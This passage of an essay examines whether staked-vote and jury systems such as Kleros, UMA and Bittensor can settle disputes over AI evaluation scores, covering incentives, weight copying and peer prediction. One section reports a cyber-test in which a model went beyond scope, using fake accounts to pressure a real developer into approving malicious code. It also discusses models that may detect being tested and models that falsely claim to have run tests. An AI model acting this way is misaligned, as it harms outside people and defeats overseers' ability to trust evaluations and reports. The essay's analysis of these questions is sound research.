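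The design does have one clear advantage over CoEvalChain: its secrecy ends when a test retires. PeerBench then publishes the questions, the models' answers, the score logs and the reviews, so outsiders can check a test that reviewers praised and report problems to the server. The customer in the 75% case could hold back the payment until that happened. Wohnig and colleagues ask other researchers to analyse the incentives with game theory, so it is still unclear whether honest reviewing is the most profitable way to take part.

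### Bittensor: grades cut down to the consensus

Bittensor has real money at stake. It consists of subnets, each with its own kind of AI work. Participants called servers (or miners) do the work. Validators stake tokens and grade the servers' work by dividing a total weight of 1 among them. Half of each payout goes to the servers and half to the validators.

For each server, the system finds the highest grade, or weight, that validators with at least half of the stake support, and cuts only higher weights down to that level. The server's pay then depends on the weights after this cut, multiplied by the stake behind them.

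Validators earn through bonds, which are shares in the earnings of the servers they grade. A validator's share in a server is proportional to stake times clipped weight. In a small subnet with two servers, X and Y, validators A and B think X does most of the useful work, and C thinks Y does:

| Validator | Stake | Weight on X | Weight on Y | Weight on Y after clipping | Share of validators' pay |
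|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 48.8% |
| **B** | 30% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6% |
| **C** | 30% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14.6% |

Clipping cuts Server Y's share of the servers' pay from 38% to 24.4%. C has as much stake as B but earns two-fifths as much once the bonds have had time to settle. On a payout of 100 tokens, B gets 18.3 and C gets 7.3.

C might own server Y and be grading it generously. The rule is meant to stop this abuse, and it does so fairly well here. But C might instead be the only validator who looked closely enough to see that Y's work is better, and would still earn only 7.3 tokens. C could earn 15 by giving the same grades as A and B without looking at any work, because all three would then split the validators' 50 tokens by stake.

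Bittensor's bonds move only a tenth of the way towards their new value at each update, so they take about seven updates to cover half the distance. This gradual movement is supposed to reward validators who discover a good server early. However, the default setting also applies the full clipping penalty to bonds, so an early discoverer gets no credit for a grade above the consensus. With no penalty on bonds, C would earn 22.7% of the validators' pay instead of 14.6%. According to Bittensor's documentation, the full penalty may be undesirable for honest explorers, and each subnet can lower it. These were the rules in late November 2026, although subnets that switch on the Yuma3 option calculate bonds differently.

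The protection depends on honest validators holding most of the stake. Bittensor tested this in simulated networks of 512 participants, including 64 validators, where an honest group with 60% of the stake faced a coordinated group with 40%. When validators within each group gave identical grades, the honest group kept its share as long as it produced at least 60% of the useful work. That threshold rose to 67% when grades varied by 20% of their average, and to 73% when they varied by 40%. Variation on Bittensor is usually between 20% and 40%. At 40%, an attacker with 40% of the stake who does 30% of the useful work can eventually gain a majority.

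That result matters for AI evaluation because honest evaluators often get different scores. The more they differ, the harder it is to tell a biased grade from an unlucky run, and the less stake an attacker needs.

Bittensor shows that people will grade AI work for money under a rule like this. It is much weaker evidence that their grades are accurate, because the system divides tokens without later checking the grades against a known answer. According to the documentation, the method is a solution for "subjective utility", where quality has no objective measure. For measurable work, it describes simpler checks as usually enough, such as having several people repeat the same computation. The 75% dispute concerns a test with an answer key, so it would seem to count as measurable work, but outsiders can't repeat the run because the test items are secret.

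### Bets on the top AI model

UMA's voters come closest to ruling on AI evaluations in Polymarket's AI markets. In one, *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, 7,380 traders bet on which company would lead the Arena text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 30 June 2026, and trading volume was $5 million. Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena, shows its users answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into scores.

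The rules leave very little to judgement. They name the web page, the column and the time, and require "style control", an adjustment for things like length and formatting, to be off. If the page is down, the market waits for it to come back. If two models have the same rank, the one with the higher unrounded score wins, and if those scores are also equal, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins. A separate market, Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, covered the same leaderboard with style control on, so the two could in principle have had different winners.

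These details have changed over time. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025*, which drew $6 million in volume, used the Arena score directly, while the June 2026 market used rank first. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* has the same alphabetical tie-break and is due to settle on 31 December. Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20?*, a small market on individual models, broke exact ties by the spelling of the model's name. "claude-opus-4-6" would have won a tie with "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" because its name is shorter.

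Close results are normal on this leaderboard. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). That seven-point gap is within the margin of error, and on the usual Elo scale it means that users would prefer the leader in about 51% of direct comparisons. A bet on the top model would therefore have depended on a difference that may be pure chance. A bet on the top company would have been safe that week, since the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Wonder, was 16 points behind the leader.

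No AI-leaderboard market is known to have reached a vote by UMA's token holders. Disputes are rare on Polymarket. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed markets among the 140,582 that Polymarket had listed by late October 2025, or about 0.4%. More than two-thirds of the disputed markets were about sports, politics or cryptocurrency. A small AI market could have been disputed without press coverage, but anyone could check, because Polymarket's public data records each step in a market's settlement.

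A Polymarket dispute over a NASCAR race shows how a leaderboard market might still go wrong. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*, NASCAR's own leaderboard showed Denny Hamlin as the winner, without any caveat, and a trader proposed that result. NASCAR confirmed the win at 8:26 p.m., and others disputed the proposal a minute later. UMA's voters unanimously decided that the proposal had come "Too Early", which cost the trader about $30,000. Everybody agreed that Hamlin had won, but the voters had to decide whether the leaderboard had counted as final when the trader relied on it. An AI leaderboard that adds late votes or corrects its scores could cause the same argument.

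### What a leaderboard shows and whether it is right

The question in these markets is what a web page showed at a certain time. A staked vote suits this question very well because the answer is close to common knowledge and a saved copy of the page can settle most disputes afterwards.

IT之家 notes that Arena's rankings reflect users' preferences and are not a test of absolute ability. Similarly, the Kalshi contract on LiveBench's coding scores pays according to the published score, even if that score misstates a model's ability. Anthropic had added safety filters to Claude Fable 5 that also affected some harmless coding requests, and 商傳媒 reported that some experts thought the model's leading score of 85.99 already reflected them. If so, the score might be accurate for the product that customers use but too low for the underlying model.

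Voters who thought a leaderboard was wrong would probably have to confirm its result anyway. In a dispute over whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin by a deadline, a trader called willo2 argued that UMA's voters must follow Polymarket's written rules even if they find the outcome ridiculous. Another trader wanted the market to use the date of the sale, not the date the company disclosed it. UMA's voters upheld "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. A bettor who complained that the top model on Arena was not the best would have an even weaker case, because the rules name the leaderboard as the source.

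This also means a dishonest bettor could target the leaderboard instead of UMA. Wohnig and colleagues warn that open platforms such as Chatbot Arena don't verify who is voting and are vulnerable to spam and bots. Someone with a large bet on a model finishing first could try to push it up the leaderboard with fake votes. If that worked, even honest and careful UMA voters could settle the bet in the cheat's favor, because the leaderboard really would show that model in first place.

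The developer and the customer could write their contract in the same way and name the outside evaluator's published score as the source. A dispute would then be easy to settle, because anyone can read that the published score is 71%. But the outside evaluator would in effect be the oracle, and the developer would lose even if that evaluator had used the wrong settings. If the contract instead depended on what the model really scored, voters would need the test items, the logs and a reason to prefer one configuration over the other.

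## Does a disputed evaluation have an answer that voters can find?

Premise 1 holds only if the evidence points to one answer and the voters can see that evidence. Both conditions are most likely to hold when the dispute is about what score a fixed procedure gives. They are less likely to hold when one side says the procedure was unfair, and least likely when everybody accepts the score but disagrees about what it means.

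### What score the procedure gives

Even if the developer and the customer agree on every setting, a model's score changes from run to run. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues tested four models of similar size over 50 rounds on four benchmarks, with matching configurations. They calculated the "ranking inversion probability", the chance that a single paired run puts two models in the opposite order from their average scores. A tie counts as half an inversion.

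On GSM8K, the school math test, InternLM3-8B and Phi-4-mini had average scores only 0.1 points apart, and their inversion probability was 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These two models are too close for one run to separate, but the average gap between pairs of models was 5.7 points, so GSM8K is not a poor test in general. On GPQA-Diamond, the hard science test, the inversion probability ranged from 10% to 42% depending on the pair.

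Fifty rounds may not be enough to separate the two models either. If the gap between their scores follows a bell curve across runs, an average gap of 0.1 points and a 40% inversion rate imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The average of 50 such gaps has a standard error of about 0.06 points, so the real gap could still be close to zero.

The result also depends on the settings. In a separate experiment on the same test, a central evaluator with one configuration put InternLM3-8B 0.06 points ahead of Phi-4-mini, while CoEvalChain's mix of configurations put it 1.03 points ahead. If a contract were only about which model was better at school math, voters would have to choose between a near tie and a fairly clear win.

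Luck might explain the seven-point gap between the developer's 78% and the outside evaluator's 71%. When Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on a single type of chip, its scores had a standard deviation of 5.43 points on GPQA-Diamond and 0.64 on GSM8K. If scores varied as much as they did on GPQA-Diamond, two honest evaluators using identical settings would differ by seven points or more about 36% of the time. A gap that large would almost never occur with the GSM8K spread, so voters would then have good reason to suspect a mistake or a lie.

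The two sides could give their dispute a clearer answer by writing a contract that names the settings and requires an average of 50 runs. At a standard deviation of 5.43 points, that average would have a standard error of 0.77 points, which is precise enough to settle the dispute unless the model's real average is within about a point and a half of 75%. But anyone with the test items could then compute the answer without a vote.

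### Whether the procedure was fair

In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, the leaderboard now called Arena. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the different version it released to the public later ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own policies. Meta also denied accusations that it had trained its models on test items.

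Users had preferred the experimental version's answers, and the reported score matched the one the evaluation produced. The dispute was about whether Meta should have used that score to advertise Llama 4.

Voters could have answered part of this. Anyone could give the released model the same prompts and see that its answers differed from the ones on LMArena. Voters would have had a much harder time finding out whether the training data contained test items, because Meta held most of the evidence. Whether it was fair to enter a special version depends on what the rules allowed at the time. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what LMArena expected of developers, which suggests the policy left some room for interpretation.

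Selective reporting causes a similar problem. Qwen3-14B averaged 61.73 on GPQA-Diamond in the single-chip comparison. If a developer collected five scores for a model like this and published only the best one, the published score would be about 68 on average, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Voters who saw only that number could not tell that the developer had picked it, because it is a genuine score. They would need a record of every run, which the developer would have to start before knowing the results.

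A contract can settle much of this in advance. It might specify that only the public version counts, that the first complete run is final, and that the developer must not train on the test items. Voters would then decide whether the developer broke a rule. If the contract requires only that the evaluation be "fair", they must also decide what fairness requires, and their pay depends on guessing what other voters think it requires.

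### What the result means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

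Voters with the transcripts could check the count of nine if they agreed on what the test allowed. The disagreement between Anthropic and AISI is harder to settle. Both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have detected that they were being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour during tests, so a jury that saw only the test results would have little evidence for choosing between them. Disputes over whether a model is deceptive, or did badly on purpose, have the same difficulty.

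Risk assessments are harder still because much of the evidence is confidential. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the argument using Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

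Jurkovic and colleagues changed their view of one part of the argument after seeing examples withheld from the public version. They came to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

Suppose a public jury had voted in September on whether the risk was low. It would have had the redacted report, which gives conclusions such as that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but not the examples that troubled METR. The jury might well have voted "low" and agreed with METR's overall conclusion, but only by relying on evidence of good monitoring that METR came to doubt. If asked whether the monitoring was as good as the public report suggested, the jury would probably have been wrong.

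A jury voting after 20 October could have read METR's review. Each juror could then have expected the others to follow the best-informed outsider, so METR's opinion would have been the obvious answer to agree on, and the vote would mostly have repeated it.

METR's work on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is an even clearer example, because the question includes a number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said the real figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"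 would have been more informative than "less than two".

A jury deciding whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two would have seen a clear "no" in the public report, but the private evidence made the question much closer. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

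Accord's encrypted evidence could let jurors read the private report without making it public, but the developer may not agree to share it with them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. Anthropic is unlikely to send the same information to as many as 56 anonymous jurors, some of whom might work for those developers.

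Even full access to the evidence might not be enough for voters to find the answer. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Later events may not settle the question either, since a catastrophe can fail to occur even when the risk was high.

### When a larger jury helps

Schuh calculates how much appeals help with the Condorcet jury formula. For an odd number of jurors N who judge independently and are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

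P(N, p) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

Here k is the number of jurors who are right, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of N. With three jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

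| Each juror is right | Panel of 3 is right | Panel of 31 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 99.0% |
| 50% of the time | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 12.8% |

Jurors could easily end up in the last row when an interested party, such as a developer with a secret test, chooses what to publish.

The formula works best when jurors can run the test themselves. A juror who ran InternLM3-8B and Phi-4-mini once each on GSM8K and voted for the higher score would agree with the 50-round ranking about 60% of the time. Because the chance errors in different jurors' runs are independent, a panel of 31 such jurors would be right 87% of the time. But their vote would just be an indirect way of averaging repeated runs.

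Jurors who all read the same evidence can make the same mistake. Schuh lists several causes, including shared sources of information, common misinformation, professional bias and evidence shaped by a single operator. For example, suppose the evidence is good in 80% of disputes and misleading in the other 20%. If each juror is right 80% of the time when the evidence is good and 30% of the time when it is misleading, each is still right 70% of the time overall, as in the first row of the table.

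A panel of three is now right 76% of the time, and a panel of 31 is right about 80% instead of 99%. The larger panel is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading. Overall, it does about as well as three to five independent jurors would. Adding a thousand more jurors would not raise its accuracy above 80%, because they would read the same misleading evidence.

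In the 75% dispute, the developer might give every appeal panel the same selection of logs. If that selection caused a mistake, the jurors would need new evidence to correct it, such as the missing logs or an independent run.

### Guessing and judging

The Oxford legal scholars Horst Eidenmüller and Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel raise a more basic objection in *Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026). They argue that most disputes that reach a system like Kleros or UMA probably have no focal point. If the right answer were obvious, the two sides would settle and save the cost of a dispute. Their failure to settle is usually evidence that reasonable people disagree. Voters could try to agree on whatever seems fair, but fairness is often what the two sides are arguing about.

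Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel also point out that a focal point can be wrong, which they call a "phony focal point". If voters think most of the others share a prejudice or a misunderstanding, they profit by voting in line with it. The result can be stable, like the false equilibrium in SchellingCoin.

The argument about settlement seems too strong. People also pursue weak cases to delay a payment or in the hope that the other side will give up. The developer might dispute a clear 71% if the bond were $750 and the contract were worth $1 million. Even a careful evaluator can start a dispute by making a mistake that becomes obvious once somebody reads the logs. A dispute is therefore some evidence that the answer is unclear, but not very strong evidence.

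The argument about phony focal points is much harder to answer. The machine-learning engineers on a jury might all believe that a well-known laboratory would not misreport a score, or that models from a certain company always cheat on tests. Either belief could decide the vote even if the logs contradicted it.

Kleros replies that some option will still seem more likely than the others to attract votes, even if none is obvious. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel call this a mere assertion. But jurors do have more to go on than a list of options, because each Kleros court has written policies and both sides can submit evidence and arguments. Lesaege and colleagues describe the task as finding the correct result "when applying a set of rules". One such rule is to vote "refuse to arbitrate" if the decision is part of illegal activity. A juror who had never thought about such cases could expect the others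 to follow it.

A court for AI evaluations could do the same. Its policy might be that if two honest evaluators used different settings, the settings in the test's official instructions count. Jurors in the 75% dispute would then only have to check which evaluator followed the instructions. The rule might not be the best one, but both sides would know it before they signed the contract. Written policies therefore work well for disputes about settings and reasonably well for disputes about fairness. They help less in deciding why newer models behaved better in AISI's tests, because jurors could follow a rule about which explanation to accept and still accept a false one.

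Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel would object to Kleros even if its verdicts were always right. An arbitrator is supposed to look for the best-justified answer, discuss it with any colleagues and give reasons, but Kleros jurors vote in secret, and the system counts their votes without weighing their arguments. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel conclude that the result is not legally an arbitral award, although Kleros thinks its process fits within the rules for binding arbitration.

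This matters because courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce arbitral awards under the New York Convention of 1958. If a smart contract already holds the payment, the customer doesn't need a court to get it back. But if the customer paid the developer directly and then won the vote, the developer could refuse to return the money, and the customer might not be able to enforce the verdict as an award.

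The distinction between guessing the majority's answer and judging the case is less clear for the voters themselves. If they expect each other to read the logs carefully, both take the same work. The work differs when voters expect the others to rely on something else, such as an earlier verdict.

### The Zelenskyy suit market

A 2025 Polymarket bet on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July shows how this can happen. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July. After nine days and several disputes, UMA's process changed the result to "no". Trading volume reached $242 million.

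Anybody could look at photographs of the outfit, but people disagreed about whether it was a suit. A menswear expert told *Wired* that it met the technical definition but that most people would not think of it as one. Another possible test was what the press called it. One angry trader argued that articles in reputable outlets were more than enough to establish a "credible reporting consensus" for "yes".

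UMA's voters also had a precedent from May, when they decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. A voter in July could expect the others to remember that decision, which would have made "no" a strong focal point even for voters who thought the expert's technical definition was right. The Defiant does not establish why people voted as they did. Critics blamed large UMA holders, although there was no proof of manipulation.

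Following a precedent can be reasonable. Courts do it so that people can predict how they will decide, and traders who knew about the May decision had fair warning. But on a blockchain, a vote for consistency looks the same as a vote based on the evidence. The payment rule gave voters a reason to repeat the May decision even if it was wrong.

More than 57% of the volume, about $138 million, came in the last six days, after the market should already have settled. By then no new event could change whether Zelenskyy had worn a suit before July, so traders were in effect betting on how UMA would rule.

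In a contract about an AI model, the word "deceptive" could cause the same trouble as "suit". Suppose a model tells a user that it ran a test when its log shows that it didn't. Under a technical definition, any false statement that contradicts the model's records might count as deception. Other people would use the word only if the model was trying to mislead the user. Voters could agree on what the log shows and still disagree about the answer. An earlier verdict on a similar model might then decide the case. Voters could avoid that argument if the contract depended only on whether the model had reported a test that was missing from its log, but they would no longer be deciding whether the model was deceptive.

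## Will voters do the work, or copy and guess?

A voter who can predict the verdict without reading the evidence has little reason to read it. This would undermine premise 2, that studying a case pays better than copying or guessing.

In SchellingCoin the reward and the penalty are equal, but other systems set them separately. Let R be the reward for matching the verdict and D the penalty for missing it. Studying costs c and raises the chance of a match from g to p, and each extra match earns R and avoids losing D. Studying is the better choice only if

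(p − g)(R + D) > c.

Both p and g are chances of agreeing with the verdict, which may be false.

In Accord's example, a juror earns about $5 if their vote matches the outcome and could lose 200 tokens if it doesn't, which is $20 if each token is worth 10 cents. Leaving aside any share of other jurors' stakes, if studying the logs raises the chance of a match from 60% to 90%, it is worth 0.3 × $25, or $7.50. An hour of the juror's time is probably worth more than that. Even if the time were worth only $5, the juror would lose an average of $2.50 per case by studying and $5 by guessing, and so would do better not to serve.

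If a proper check means rerunning the test, at $100 per juror, the fee has to be about $133 and the penalty $200 for studying to break even and guessing to earn nothing. Three jurors would then cost $400, and Accord's largest panel of 31 would cost about $4,100. That is affordable for a $1 million contract but not for a small one. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, an early forum discussion, points out that five jurors at $20 each would use up 20% of a $500 dispute.

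UMA's payments are smaller relative to stake. A voter with 1,000 UMA gains about 0.54 UMA for a correct vote and loses 1 for a wrong one, so the same improvement from 60% to 90% is worth less than half a token to them, compared with 460 tokens to a voter with a million. Reading the evidence takes both voters about the same time, so the small holder has much more reason to copy.

Higher pay does not always help, because p depends on what the other voters do. If they all vote at random, a juror who has found the truth matches the majority no more often than a guesser. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, prove that nobody making any effort is an equilibrium under every payment rule of this kind.

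In simulated juries of 100 people, jurors started with some effort and adjusted it over 50 rounds. When the reward was small, verdicts were mostly random. Once the reward passed a sharp threshold, juries with enough well-informed members usually found the truth, but juries with too many misinformed members usually missed it. Misinformed jurors are those whose opinions get worse with more study, as could happen if the developer chose the evidence.

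### Always voting for the usual answer

Kleros' *Uncommon answers* describes how Kleros uses a similar comparison to set its fees and penalties. Kleros estimates p from how often jurors have matched the final ruling, and g from how often the most common ruling wins, since a lazy juror can vote for that ruling every time. In its Humanity Court, which helps keep fakes and duplicates off a list of real people, "reject" wins about 85% of cases, so the penalty has to be almost six times the fee before a juror who always votes "reject" loses money. If one answer won 95% of the time, the penalty would have to be about 20 times the fee, and one honest mistake would be very expensive.

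AI evaluations could have this problem if most evaluators are honest. Suppose 95% of disputed scores are correct, and a careful juror matches the verdict 99% of the time. With a penalty of 20 times the fee, a juror who studies each case earns, on average, only 84% of one fee more per case than a juror who approves every score unread. This difference shrinks as evaluators become more reliable. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) gives the usual name for such apathy on blockchains, the "verifier's dilemma".

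Kleros has considered paying more for the rare answer. In its example, jurors earn half the value of their effort when they correctly choose the common answer and 10.8 times the value of their effort when they correctly choose the rare one. This roughly halves the penalty the court needs. But the court would have to keep a pool of money to pay for the expensive verdicts, and jurors would gain a lot by agreeing to choose the rare answer when it was false.

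### Weight copying on Bittensor

Bittensor's validators could see each other's grades, or weights, before submitting their own. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, many large copiers waited for the grades to appear, calculated the stake-weighted median for each server and submitted that. They earned more per token than any single honest validator, because honest validators disagree with each other a little and lose pay for it, while copiers submit the consensus itself.

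Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, modelled this problem in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024). Each round, every validator decides whether to pay to examine the servers, and then which grades to report. Under simplifying assumptions, including that one validator's grades do not change the servers' pay, a validator earns the most in that round by reporting the consensus.

The proposed remedy was commit-reveal, which hides grades for a time so that copiers can see only old ones. To test it, Opentensor took about two days of records from 30 subnets in May 2024 and added an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always submitted the latest consensus it could see. Opentensor then varied how long grades stayed hidden, up to 22.8 hours, and compared the copier's earnings per token with the median validator's.

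| Hiding time needed to push the copier below the median | Number of subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 8.4 hours | 6 |
| 10.8 to 22.8 hours | 9 |
| No tested time was enough | 10 |

A copier may keep copying even when it earns less than the median validator. Its alternative is to lend its stake to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of the earnings. Copying therefore pays better as long as it earns more than 82% of what honest validators earn, which it did in all 30 subnets. On five of them, with a long enough delay, the copier still earned about 95% as much as the median validator, and it had no grading costs.

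Longer delays also slow the discovery of good new servers. They work against copying only if servers' quality changes in the meantime. If it doesn't, the old consensus is still accurate and, in Bittensor's words, "nothing can prevent weight copying".

A second remedy, "liquid alpha", changes how quickly validators' bonds follow new grades. In simulations in Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), liquid alpha cut the copier's share of pay by a quarter in the fifth round when one server's quality jumped by a large amount. When the jump was small, liquid alpha cut the share by only 6%, and from the eighth round it helped the copier.

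By 2026, commit-reveal was on by default for new subnets, according to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*, although its *Commit Reveal* guide still listed it as off. The default delay is about 72 minutes, according to *commit_reveal_period*. In the 2024 simulation, that would have been enough on only five of the 30 subnets, though the subnets may behave differently now. Some subnets could not use commit-reveal at all in March, according to a developer's comment in the discussion thread *Proof of Weights*, and the developers were planning a more flexible version.

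In August 2025, the staking company TrustedStake said the difference in yield between copiers and other validators was now "negligible", according to The Tao Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. The company presented this as progress, and it is better than copiers earning more. But copiers still come out ahead at equal yields, because honest validators have to pay for their evaluations.

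*Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an empirical study, found that validators' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (0.80 to 0.95) than with their agreement with the consensus (about 0.50). It suggests basing rewards more on agreement to discourage copying. I think this would probably backfire wherever copiers can see recent grades, because copying the median produces nearly perfect agreement.

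A model's score on a fixed test hardly changes from one week to the next, so if a network kept grading the same models, voters could easily copy earlier scores. One possible remedy, which Opentensor mentions but leaves for future work, is to slip in check cases whose answers somebody already knows. Suppose one case in 20 is a check, and studying a case costs $5 and raises a voter's accuracy from 60% to 90%. If these checks were the only reason to study, the penalty for failing one would have to exceed $333. An honest voter who studied every case would still fail a check and pay the penalty in one case out of 200. Unlike the other remedies, this one compares votes with the truth, but voters have to trust whoever supplies the answers.

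### What a sealed vote cannot stop

The 75% dispute has no earlier verdict to copy, and sealed votes would stop jurors from reading each other's answers on the blockchain, but jurors could still tell each other how they voted. Lesaege and colleagues list several ways to make such a disclosure credible. A juror can publish the salt, give a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed vote is "yes" without opening it, or sign a smart contract that destroys a deposit if the vote turns out to be "no". With such a contract, jurors can agree on a verdict in advance and trust each other to keep to it.

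In 2015 the Ethereum Foundation published an idea for making it risky for jurors to reveal their votes. After jurors seal their votes, anyone may bet that a particular juror is more likely than average to have voted "yes". If 60% of all votes turn out to be "yes" and the bet is for $10, the bettor wins $4 from a juror who voted "yes" and pays $6 to one who voted "no". Betting on random jurors breaks even on average. But a bettor who knows a juror voted "yes" wins $4 without risk, so jurors who revealed their votes would have to worry that their allies might secretly bet against them.

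The scheme also penalizes predictable jurors. The Foundation's example is a vote on the price of bitcoin in which some voters are known to follow the exchange Bitstamp and others Bitfinex. Anyone who watches both exchanges can predict their votes and bet accordingly. If there were no bets, voters might all settle on one exchange without having to communicate.

Jurors in an evaluation dispute could likewise follow a leaderboard or the first well-known engineer to post an opinion. If 31 jurors all copy the same engineer, their votes are only as reliable as that engineer's judgement, even if the ballot is sealed.

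Because an appeal can overturn a panel's majority, Lesaege and colleagues think some Kleros courts could even let jurors vote in public. However, when an appeal moves to a more general court, Kleros's policy is that the new jurors should uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills the case needs and see no evidence of an attack. This makes sense for a dispute over a Korean translation when the new jurors don't know Korean. In a technical dispute about an AI evaluation, it could leave the first panel knowing that nobody will check its work.

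### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to reward informative answers instead of popular ones. Under many of these rules, each voter gives an answer and also predicts how the others will vote. Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, proposed a rule that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether a model reached 75%, when in fact it did not. Forty have read the logs and vote "no", but they expect only 30% of voters to agree because the developer's 78% score got a lot of publicity. The other 60 believe the publicity, vote "yes" and expect 10% to vote "no". "No" wins under Prelec's rule, despite being the minority answer, because it gets 40% of the vote and the average forecast was 18%. The two groups' forecasts differ because the people who read the logs know that others are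 making a mistake, while the people making it don't know they are wrong.

The rule can also pick a false answer. Say the model did score 78%, but ten of the 100 voters believe that its developer always cheats. They know their view is unusual and expect 8% of voters to share it, while the other 90 expect 2%. The average forecast for "no" is 2.6%, but 10% vote "no", so "no" wins again. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* objects instead that the rule suits people who want a safe, standard answer from experts who coordinate. To get true answers that go against the experts, it recommends something closer to a prediction market.

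Voters also need a reason to answer honestly. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment rule that Kleros takes from work by Radanovic and Faltings, pairs each voter with a random peer. One part of the voter's payment is 1/y if their answers match, where y is the share of votes the peer predicted for that answer, and zero if they differ. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

A voter in the example has read the logs and expects 30% of the others to vote "no". A peer who votes "no" will also have forecast 30%, so voting "no" earns 0.3 × 1/0.3, or 1 on average. Voting "yes" earns an average of 0.7 × 1/0.9, or 0.78, because a peer who votes "yes" will have forecast 90% for "yes". The honest vote, "no", therefore earns more even though the voter expects to be in the minority. If pay depended on matching the majority, the same voter would choose "yes".

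But everyone could vote "yes" without reading anything and forecast 100% "yes". Every pair would match and every forecast would be perfect. Each voter would earn 1 for the match, just like an honest voter, without the effort of reading. Researchers call this an uninformative equilibrium because the votes carry no information about the case.

Opentensor describes a rule that removes the reward for always voting the same way when voters have several tasks. It pays two voters based on how often they agree on the same task, minus how often their answers match on different tasks. If everybody always votes "yes", these two rates are equal and the payment is zero. If voters answer honestly and half the true answers are "yes", they agree on every shared task but their answers match on only half the pairs of different tasks, so they get paid. A single dispute does not provide enough tasks to use this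 rule. Even with many disputes, voters could choose "yes" for every famous laboratory and "no" for the rest, and they would earn as much as if they had read the evidence.

Rules that only compare reports with each other also have trouble when something shifts every report by the same amount. In *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, a study of physical sensor networks, Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026) prove that no such rule can deter a manipulation that affects every sensor equally, provided the rule never pays an honest source less for a higher true value. The differences between the readings stay the same, so every peer score does too. A developer who trained a model on the test items would similarly raise the model score that every honest evaluator reports. The evaluators could notice only if some of them used fresh items.

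Collusion is also a problem on a blockchain, where one person can often get several votes. Kleros gives the example of an attacker who has two votes and expects honest voters to split 67% to 33%. The attacker casts both for the less popular answer and falsely forecasts that only 10% of voters will choose it. If the rule happens to pair these two votes, each earns 10 instead of about 3.

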